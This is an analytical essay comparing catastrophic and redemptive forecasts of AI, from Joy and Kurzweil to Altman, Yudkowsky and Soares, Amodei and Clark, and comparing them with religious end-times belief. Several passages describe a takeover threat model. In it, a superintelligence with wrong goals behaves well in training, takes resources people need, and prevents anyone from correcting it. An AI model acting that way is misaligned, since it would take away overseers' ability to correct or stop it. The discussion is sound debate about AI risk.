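In the autumn of 1998, Ray Kurzweil gave Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, part of a forthcoming book that described people gaining near immortality by becoming one with their machines. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) accepted most of the technical forecast. He had expected chips to stop improving around 2010, but new work on molecular electronics persuaded him that they could improve for another thirty years. He wrote that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which requires a doubling every 18 months.

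Joy most feared technologies that copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but an engineered germ, a tiny self-copying machine or a robot that builds robots can multiply. Nuclear weapons also required rare materials and large facilities, but he thought the new technologies would require little more than knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups or even one person. Decades of struggling to make software reliable had also taught him that engineers overestimate their ability to design things.

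Joy considered defences and rejected them. An artificial immune system against self-copying machines, for instance, might itself attack living things. He instead proposed "relinquishment", by which he meant giving up research that is too dangerous. His main precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which led to an international ban in 1972. The precedent is weaker than he suggested, because the Soviet Union signed the ban and then secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme. Joy recognised that inspecting commercial laboratories would be harder than inspecting military ones and would reduce people's privacy.

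Kurzweil replied that relinquishment would mean telling millions of cancer patients that nobody would develop their treatments. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), the philosopher Max More called Joy's proposal unrealistic. He also denied that people who choose to increase their abilities lose any of their humanity.

Kurzweil and Joy may have agreed about the odds of human survival. Joy quotes Kurzweil as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", and cites the philosopher John Leslie's estimate of at least a 30% risk of extinction. A 60% chance of survival fits both estimates. But Kurzweil thought that people who moved their minds into machines would live on, so he saw a great deal to gain. Joy doubted that anything human would survive the transfer, and with so little to gain, a 40% risk of extinction looks absurd.

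Joy and the roboticist Hans Moravec described the same event but judged it by different values, so no measurement could settle their disagreement. In the passages that Joy quotes, Moravec compares people to the marsupials of South America, which northern mammals displaced within a few thousand years of reaching the continent. He says robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live, although governments could tax the robots and support people in comfort, "perhaps for a long while". Moravec nevertheless welcomed this future. In *Mind Children* (1988) he described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants and thought little would be lost if they took over. Joy answered that such robots "would in no sense be our children".

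Joy thought it quite likely that engineers would learn to build self-copying molecular machines within twenty years, but they have not. His worry about engineered diseases remains much more plausible.

### Altman, Yudkowsky and Soares

In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. He expected systems that reach new insights in 2026 and thought useful robots might follow in 2027. He wrote that researchers were already using AI to improve AI, and called this a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement. He expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but the world to become so much richer that governments could consider policies they had never been able to afford. He predicted that these changes would feel "impressive but manageable".

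Three months later, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They give no date for superintelligence but think it is close enough that development should halt immediately. They argue that developers train an AI system until it behaves well rather than writing its goals directly, and that the drives behind its good behaviour in training may produce different behaviour afterwards. People, for example, evolved a taste for sugar because it supplied energy, then invented sweeteners that supply none. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence with slightly wrong goals would still seek the energy and materials that people need, and would be able to take them.

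Altman agrees that this kind of failure is possible. He describes social media feeds as misaligned AI because they serve users' short-term impulses at the expense of what they want in the long run. He proposes to "solve the alignment problem" first, then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. He doesn't explain why the first step should succeed in time or what companies should do if it doesn't. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi complains that Altman tries to reassure readers when the default outcome is bad.

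The two texts differ most over whether people can correct their mistakes. Altman expects many mistakes, some serious, and trusts society to learn from them. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would prevent anyone from correcting it, so developers must succeed on the first attempt. If developers make 20 serious mistakes over the coming decades, the chance that at least one is irreversible is 2% if each has a one-in-1,000 chance of being so, and 64% if each has a one-in-20 chance.

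So far, the incidents of 2026 fit Altman's expectation, because companies found out what their agents had done and stopped them. But those agents weren't capable enough to resist for long, so the incidents don't test what Yudkowsky and Soares predict about superintelligence.

### Amodei's two essays

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote one essay on how AI could be catastrophic and another on how it could be redemptive. Both define "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and can run as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

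In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicted that such AI would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. He reasoned that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few people often make these discoveries, and some come decades later than they could have. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, for about 25 years before anyone realised that it could edit genes. Amodei therefore thinks that adding many clever researchers could raise the rate of discovery tenfold. He doubts that they could fit a century of progress into one year, because cells and patients take time to respond and some experiments must follow others.

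Amodei's tenfold figure is the weak point in his argument. Bloom and colleagues found that drug research became far less productive as it grew. For the figure to hold, greater intelligence would have to speed up medical progress much more than adding researchers has. That is possible, but his few examples can't establish it.

The second essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, appeared on 26 January 2026. In it, Amodei asks what a national security adviser should fear if the imagined country of geniuses suddenly appeared. His answers include AI with hostile goals, terrorists who use it to make biological weapons, and governments that use it to seize power. He rejects the claim that training will inevitably make AI seek power. He says his company's research has found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from, rather than pursuing a single goal. He still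 considers misaligned AI a real danger, because some of the strange behaviour that training produces could be persistent and destructive.

The two essays are compatible. The first describes what could happen "if everything goes right", and the second what could go wrong on the way. A reader of only one could easily take Amodei for a prophet of salvation or of doom. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommends the second more for its remedies than for its warnings.

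Some of his views did change. In 2024 he thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. In January 2026 he thought it could be one to two years away, so his earliest date was now about a year later. In the first essay he hoped AI would favour democracy if democracies led its development. In the second he ranked democracies just behind China's government among those who might abuse AI, and he also listed AI companies.

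In January he also called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because competitors and authoritarian states would carry on. By September he was asking the industry to coordinate the pace of its progress.

### Clark's lecture and the declarations of 2026

On 17 October 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an International Monetary Fund meeting in Bangkok that the singularity had begun that year. In the text, which he published two days later in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he predicted faster progress across all of science, with great wealth and potentially great peril. He chose to concentrate on the benefits and how countries could share them, and promised to write about the dangers later. He acknowledged that he both describes AI's progress and helps bring it about.

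Clark's evidence includes AI systems that have proposed solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, designed viruses from scratch and operated laboratory equipment remotely. He contrasts this with a half-century decline in research productivity. These examples show that AI can contribute to frontier research, but not that research as a whole has become more productive. He also reports that Anthropic's researchers write almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years, far more than the 1.9-fold speed-up that METR estimated there. Clark notes that the same improvement in coding brought both better cyberattacks and better defences.

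Other technology leaders made similar declarations that year, most of which Kahn collected in November.

| Speaker | Declaration in 2026 | Apparent meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | "We have entered the singularity" | Undefined |
| Altman | It has begun, and will be "hugely positive" | A gradual rise, judging by his 2025 essay |
| Patrick and John Collison, founders of Stripe | The world entered it on 1 January | A sudden jump in business activity |
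| Clark | It began this year | Science moving too fast for people to keep up easily |
| Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind | Humanity is "in the foothills" | Something mostly still ahead |

The Collisons admitted that the term is "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Under Vinge's definition, the declarations are true only if machines with greater-than-human intelligence are driving progress. Kurzweil's definition is even stricter, because it requires that people and computers essentially merge (Fortune, 2026). That hasn't happened, so all the declarations are premature in his sense. If the term means only that AI is visibly speeding up some kinds of work, most of the declarations are true but not very remarkable.

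Altman's vocabulary is especially confusing. He wrote in 2025 that humanity had passed the event horizon, which is a boundary, but in the same essay he described progress as a smooth exponential curve, which has no boundary to pass. He also confidently described life beyond the event horizon, where people still love their families and swim in lakes.

### What produces the difference

The table compares the texts on five questions.

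| Text | Expected pace | Will machines do as people intend? | Who holds power? | Can people steer events? | What is a good outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 1999–2005 | Human-level AI around 2029, merger around 2045 | Mostly, as people merge with them | Enhanced people | Yes, but not by broad bans | Escape from ageing and death |
| Joy, 2000 | Intelligent robots possible by 2030 | Probably not | Small groups, or machines | Yes, by giving up some research soon | People survive and care for one another |
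| Moravec, 1988–1998 | Human-level machines by 2040 | For a while, under strict laws | Eventually machines | Only for a time | Machine descendants flourish |
| Altman, 2025 | Superintelligence is close | Yes, if researchers solve alignment | Everyone, if access is cheap | Yes, by correcting mistakes | Abundance that people share |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | No date, but urgent | No, with present methods | Machines | Only by stopping first | Humanity survives |
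| Amodei, 2024 | Powerful AI possible by 2026 | Yes, by assumption | Democracies, he hopes | Yes, with great effort | Health, prosperity and freedom |
| Amodei, 2026 | Powerful AI possible in one to two years | Uncertain | Whoever controls the AI | Yes, but not by stopping | The same, if people avoid the dangers |
| Clark, 2026 | The singularity has begun | A question for later | Many countries, if they prepare | Yes, with foresight and restraint | Shared wealth and better health |

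The catastrophic and redemptive readings differ because their authors disagree about whether a person can survive as a machine (Kurzweil and Joy), whether mistakes can be corrected (Altman against Yudkowsky and Soares) and whether humanity's replacement by machines would be a loss (Moravec and Joy). The expected pace of change explains very little of the difference, since Joy took his timetable largely from the optimists and Altman's is at least as fast as that of Yudkowsky and Soares. Amodei's essays differ from each other mainly because one of them assumes success.

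Evidence that AI is progressing faster therefore doesn't favour the redemptive reading over the cataclysmic one. But faster progress makes it more urgent to steer AI's development, because people have less time to notice mistakes and agree on what to do about them.

### Large changes with mixed results

A third possibility is that technology will change a great deal and the results will be mixed, as they have been before. When Joy took his fears to the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid argued in 2001 that Joy considered what technologies could do but neglected how societies would respond. Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar view in arguing that AI should be treated as normal technology.

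Some of Joy's own examples support this reading. He mentions that overusing antibiotics produced resistant bacteria, a serious and growing problem. Yet antibiotics have saved an enormous number of lives, and few people would give them up.

Joy also discusses genetically modified crops, which already supplied more than half of American soybeans in 2000. They have since spread much further without causing the engineered plague he feared from genetic technology, but they haven't ended malnutrition either. Joy cites a 1999 newspaper column that looked forward to rice with added vitamin A. The Philippines approved that rice for commercial planting only in 2021, and a court revoked the permit in 2024. Neither the optimists nor the pessimists of 2000 had allowed for the public opposition, regulators and judges that slowed even a technology with obvious benefits.

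History is a good reason to start with this reading, but it has two limits. First, a technology that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it, so survivors would see a history without such cases whatever the risk had been. Second, people made the adjustments to earlier inventions themselves. Society can ban a bad pesticide, but it may respond less well to a problem with AI if it has come to rely on AI for the response.

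"Mixed results" could include an attack with an engineered disease that killed millions, which would be a catastrophe even if most people survived and later benefited from better medicine. Amodei considers such an attack plausible enough that Anthropic runs extra software to block requests for help with biological weapons. That software accounts for close to 5% of the cost of running some models.

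### Do interests explain the readings?

Nearly everyone in this debate benefits from being believed. Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, argues that most people who call AI dangerous need it to be dangerous because that makes them important. He says they first predicted mass unemployment, then switched to predicting extinction in late 2023, when the jobs had not disappeared. He points out that US unemployment stayed between 4.3% and 4.5% through 2025 and most of 2026. Anthropic's economists found no detectable overall rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI.

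These figures are a fair reply to anyone who expected mass unemployment by now, but they can't test a forecast about machines that nobody has built. Messer's history is also wrong, since Vinge warned of human extinction in 1993 and Joy in 2000. Messer also has a stake in AI, since he co-founded Collective[i], which sells AI tools to businesses. He expects "the most magical stretch of history" that any generation has lived through.

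Journalists have raised the same suspicion about executives. Quartz describes Amodei's warning as coming "from a podium built out of venture capital", and Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) likens many of Altman's statements to sales pitches. But Altman and Amodei run competing companies with similar stakes, so they should read the future the same way if financial interest decides how people read it. Joy worked for a company that sold computers, yet he argued for giving up some of the research that better computers would make possible.

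Executives' interests are a better guide to what they agree on than to whether they stress the danger or the promise. They agree that the technology is extraordinarily powerful and that their own companies should keep building it. For example, the progressive news site Common Dreams reports that in late 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that superintelligence was arriving and that people could lose control of it, and urged the industry to leave its "default path". The statistician Will Fithian noticed that Wang never suggested that Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so. Fithian wanted companies to stop training new frontier models immediately and the United States to negotiate an agreement with China.

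Amodei's January claim that nobody could substantially slow AI deserves scrutiny because it also suited his company, which sells AI. In the same essay, he wrote that China was several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity, and that democracies could use such a lead to build AI more carefully. This implies that there was some room to slow down. He also listed AI companies among the possible threats, which is more credible because it goes against his interest.

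Campaigners and politicians have stakes too. Yudkowsky and Soares had a book to sell, and their institute depends on donors who take the risk of extinction seriously. Senator Bernie Sanders, who introduced a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligence, also wants to limit the power of large technology companies for other reasons. Some critics of those companies reject the forecast altogether. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein told her followers that there is no risk of superintelligence and that the danger comes from the people who own the technology, though the second claim could be true even if the first is false.

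None of these motives makes a claim false, and some claims can be checked without trusting the people who make them. If powerful AI arrives, drug approvals and survival rates should show within a decade whether Amodei was right about medicine. The central claim of Yudkowsky and Soares is much harder to check, because if they are right, nobody would survive to learn from the result. The best available evidence is how well developers can predict and correct the behaviour of weaker systems, which outside testers can measure only if companies give them access.

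## The comparison with religious end-times belief, and forecasts stated without it

Some critics dismiss the singularity as "the rapture of the nerds". In the rapture, which many American evangelicals expect, Christ lifts his followers off the earth before a period of disaster. Scholars of religion have compared the two beliefs closely, and much of the resemblance is real. The resemblance helps explain why forecasts of a singularity attract people, but it is weak evidence about whether they are true.

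### What scholars of religion found

*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) compares popular books about robots, mainly by Moravec and Kurzweil, with ancient Jewish and Christian texts such as the Book of Revelation. In the ancient texts, evil makes good people suffer, but God will soon defeat it and give the righteous glorified bodies in a new kingdom. In the robot books, people suffer because their bodies learn slowly, forget quickly and die, but technology will soon let them move their minds into machines and live for ever. Machines may also recreate the dead. Both groups of writers treat the outcome as certain.

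CDAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, an entry in a reference work on apocalyptic movements, distinguishes the ancient writers, who thought the present world was wicked, from the AI writers, who consider it ignorant and inadequate.

Geraci attributes the AI writers' beliefs to the influence of Jewish and Christian culture, and contrasts them with attitudes in Japan. In Shinto, a Japanese religion, spiritual power can reside in manufactured objects as well as in trees and rivers. Shinto priests often performed rituals when Japanese factories introduced their first industrial robots. The contrast suggests that religion affects how people receive new machines. But Geraci selected books that express the apocalyptic outlook, so we can't tell from his comparison how many AI researchers share it. He also sets aside whether the predictions are accurate.

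*The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* (Hughes, 2012) traces the hopeful version to Francis Bacon's novel *New Atlantis*, whose scientists try to cure disease, restore youth and create new species. In the eighteenth century, Condorcet, Benjamin Franklin and William Godwin proposed that people would eventually conquer death. Hughes also cites polls that help explain the appeal of such ideas in the United States, including one from 2010 in which 41% of Americans expected Jesus to return by 2050.

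Hughes says, without citing a survey, that most believers in the singularity expect that they and other technically skilled people will be among the lucky ones who merge with superintelligence. He is himself a transhumanist, someone who wants technology to extend human lives and abilities, but he belongs to the movement's left wing and criticises the libertarians who took over its main organisation.

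The closest comparison, in *The Singularity and the Rapture* (Cole-Turner 2012), is between Kurzweil and one evangelical author, Hal Lindsey. Lindsey's 1970 bestseller *The Late Great Planet Earth* suggested that biblical prophecies about the end times could come true within about forty years of Israel's founding in 1948. Both men expect a great change within a generation, divide it into stages and claim to know those stages in advance. The table adds Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect catastrophe.

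| | Lindsey, 1970 | Kurzweil, 2005 | Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When? | By about 1988 | 2045 | No date, but urgent |
| What is the break with the past? | Believers leave the earth | Machines far surpass people | A superintelligence escapes control |
| Who is saved? | Believers in Christ | People who merge with machines | Nobody |
| How does it end? | A new heaven and earth | An intelligent universe | Human extinction |
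| What causes it? | God | Evolution and technology | AI developers |
| Can people prevent it? | No | Almost certainly not | Yes, by halting development |

Kurzweil's forecast has all four features these scholars emphasise: a near date, a total break, a chosen group and a perfected world. The catastrophic forecast has fewer of them, since it has no date and no survivors, and people can prevent the disaster. In 2012 Hughes had some reason to call Yudkowsky's institute "messianic", because it hoped to build a friendly superintelligence that would protect humanity, but the institute now wants everyone to stop trying to build superintelligence.

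### Does the resemblance count against the forecasts?

Thelot (2026) draws a stronger conclusion than the earlier scholars in *The AI Apocalypse*. Thelot argues that because warnings about AI resemble old prophecies, they matter less for policy and are more interesting as an expression of repressed ancient fears. Thelot divides end-times stories into six stages and finds all six in forecasts about AI. The AI column below follows Thelot, and the other two columns apply the same stages to nuclear war and climate change.

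| Stage | AI | Nuclear war | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flawed world | Weak bodies and limited minds | Hostile states | An economy that runs on fossil fuels |
| A prophecy | Superintelligence is coming | Physicists predict an arms race | Scientists predict warming |
| Tribulation | Lost jobs and upheaval | Crises and near misses | Heatwaves, floods and failed harvests |
| Survival at stake | Misaligned superintelligence | A full-scale nuclear exchange | Extreme warming |
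| Rescue | Researchers solve alignment | Disarmament treaties | Clean technology and a global agreement |
| Utopia | Abundance and digital life | A world without nuclear weapons | Clean, plentiful energy |

The physicists who predicted a nuclear arms race in 1945 were right, and the planet has warmed by more than 1°C since the nineteenth century. Governments would have made a serious mistake by ignoring either warning because it resembled a familiar kind of story.

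In the AI column, Thelot also combines the beliefs of people who disagree with one another, taking extinction from the pessimists and abundance mostly from the optimists. Thelot writes that the catastrophe is a necessary step towards paradise, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect no paradise to follow it. Thelot is more persuasive in asking who would benefit from technologies such as mind uploading, which only an elite might be able to afford, and this is a good question whether or not the forecasts resemble Revelation.

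How far the resemblance should lower our confidence depends on how often true warnings take the same form. Suppose someone gives a forecast a 10% chance of being right, then notices that it sounds like a prophecy. If 80% of false forecasts of upheaval sound that way and 60% of true ones do, the chance should fall only to 7.7%. If just 10% of true ones do, it should fall to 1.4%. Nobody has measured these rates. But people describe most large dangers, including real ones, as dramatic stories, so the smaller reduction is probably more accurate.

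Such a resemblance has misled scientists at least once. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had expanded from a single point. The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it sounded like the biblical creation. In 1964 astronomers detected radiation that persuaded most of their colleagues that Lemaître had been broadly right.

Some of the hopes in Hughes's history have also come true. People in rich countries now live about twice as long as people did in Bacon's day, and biologists routinely move genes between species. The perfect societies that people usually imagined alongside these advances have not appeared.

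Another version of the argument counts failures. Thelot mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions of apocalyptic events. If 200 such predictions have failed and none has succeeded, a standard rule of thumb puts the chance of the next one succeeding at about one in 200. But the rule applies only if the next prediction is of the same kind as the others. A date worked out from scripture and a forecast based on measured trends can both be wrong, but for different reasons. If we compared AI forecasts with past predictions that machines would master chess, translation or competition mathematics, the record would look much better. The estimate depends mostly on which past predictions one uses for comparison, and no choice is obviously right.

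### Replies, and errors that can be checked

Hughes quotes a list of ways the singularity differs from the rapture, which he assumes a believer added to Wikipedia. According to the list, the singularity would have natural causes, the case for it is reasoned from evidence, its outcome depends on what people do, and it involves no revenge on unbelievers. These are fair points about Good's argument, but the claim that the outcome depends on people fits Kurzweil less well, since he thinks wars and depressions have not disturbed the trends he describes.

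Others have accepted the comparison, at least in part. Kurzweil's 2005 book includes a joking picture of him as a street prophet. The Mormon Transhumanist Association sees the parallels with Mormon teaching as a reason to support transhumanism.

Some of the strongest complaints have come from people inside the field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom largely avoided the word "singularity" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* because of its utopian and almost religious associations. Max More, who defended technology against Joy, has criticized the idea of a singularity for mixing technological utopias with Christian apocalypticism. In 2024 Amodei objected to AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, and called it dangerous to treat practical goals in religious terms.

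Critics can reply that the resemblance still matters because end-times thinking leads forecasters to be too sure of a date, see only two possible outcomes and explain away their failures. This is a better argument than Thelot's because we can check whether forecasters make each of these errors.

The criticism about dates applies to Kurzweil, whose evidence can't support a forecast as exact as 2045, but hardly to Yudkowsky and Soares, who name no year.

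The charge about two outcomes fits some famous books better than researchers in general. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good results from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

Forecasters also differ in how they treat their failures. Cole-Turner observes that when a predicted date passes, believers may keep the broader faith and revise the details. Kurzweil graded his own predictions far more generously than independent volunteers did. The AI Futures Project published its own estimate that progress had fallen well short of its scenario.

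However, a prediction of disaster may have been sound even if the disaster doesn't happen, because people may have acted on the warning. In the late 1990s, as CDAMM recounts, people feared that computers that stored years as two digits would mistake 2000 for 1900 and cause social and economic chaos. Very few problems occurred, but companies and governments had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs beforehand, and people still dispute how much of that work was necessary. To avoid such disputes, a forecaster should state in advance what to expect if people act on the warning and if they don't.

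### How to state a forecast without the framing

End-times framing can do harm even when the underlying forecast is sound. If people believe progress is inevitable, they have little reason to regulate it. Hughes also warned that a small group convinced that everything is at stake may decide that ordinary laws no longer apply. His example is Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people and injured 23 in a campaign against modern technology.

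A forecaster can avoid the framing by doing five things:

1. Name a quantity or an event that others can check.
2. Give the present rate of change and a range for the future.
3. Explain the mechanism.
4. Say beforehand what would count against the forecast.
5. Say separately whether the result would be good or bad, and for whom.

Take a redemptive claim first. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that after the singularity "our mortality will be in our own hands". More recently, he has predicted that from the early 2030s medical progress will add at least a year of life for every year that passes. A version without the framing might read:

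From 1840 to 2000, life expectancy in the longest-lived country rose by about three months a year. Since then, life expectancy has risen more slowly in most rich countries. AI may speed up the search for treatments, but large gains would require slowing ageing itself, because curing every cancer would add only about three years. By 2040, life expectancy in the longest-lived country might be rising by one to six months a year. If death rates among people over 80 are falling no faster in 2040 than they are today, the hope of a rapid speed-up will have been wrong. Longer lives would be good if people stayed healthy and most could afford the treatment.

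The range is a rough judgement, and Kurzweil would reject it as far too low. But it makes the disagreement clear, because his forecast requires gains of twelve months a year, four times the historical rate. The new version omits the prospect that readers may themselves escape death, which was much of the original's appeal.

For the cataclysmic claim, take the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*:

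If developers use present methods to build AI that surpasses people at nearly everything, it could kill everyone. Estimates of the danger run from below 1% to near certainty, and the median researcher in AI Impacts' latest survey gave a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. The length of the software tasks that AI can complete doubles about every four months. Training rewards good behaviour but doesn't determine a system's goals, so a system might behave well until nobody could stop it. The danger would look smaller if outside testers could reliably predict how new models behave in unfamiliar situations, and if unauthorised actions became rarer as models became more capable. The reverse would make it look greater.

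This version is harder to remember, and it weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's message by placing their view among others. They think extinction is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, and they can still say so while following the five steps. The steps require reasons and tests, and a forecaster who has good grounds for an extreme number should give it.

Numbers can also make a terrible danger seem minor. A 10% chance of extinction, spread evenly over a century, is about one in 950 each year. That is roughly nine times an American's yearly risk of dying on the roads, and extinction would kill everyone at once. The 10% is also an opinion, because researchers can't calculate it from past cases the way insurers calculate the risk of a crash.

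The fourth step is especially important when the predicted harm is irreversible, because the tests have to use things people can observe while they can still change course. A forecaster who believes AI could kill everyone should say so plainly, even if those tests are inconclusive.
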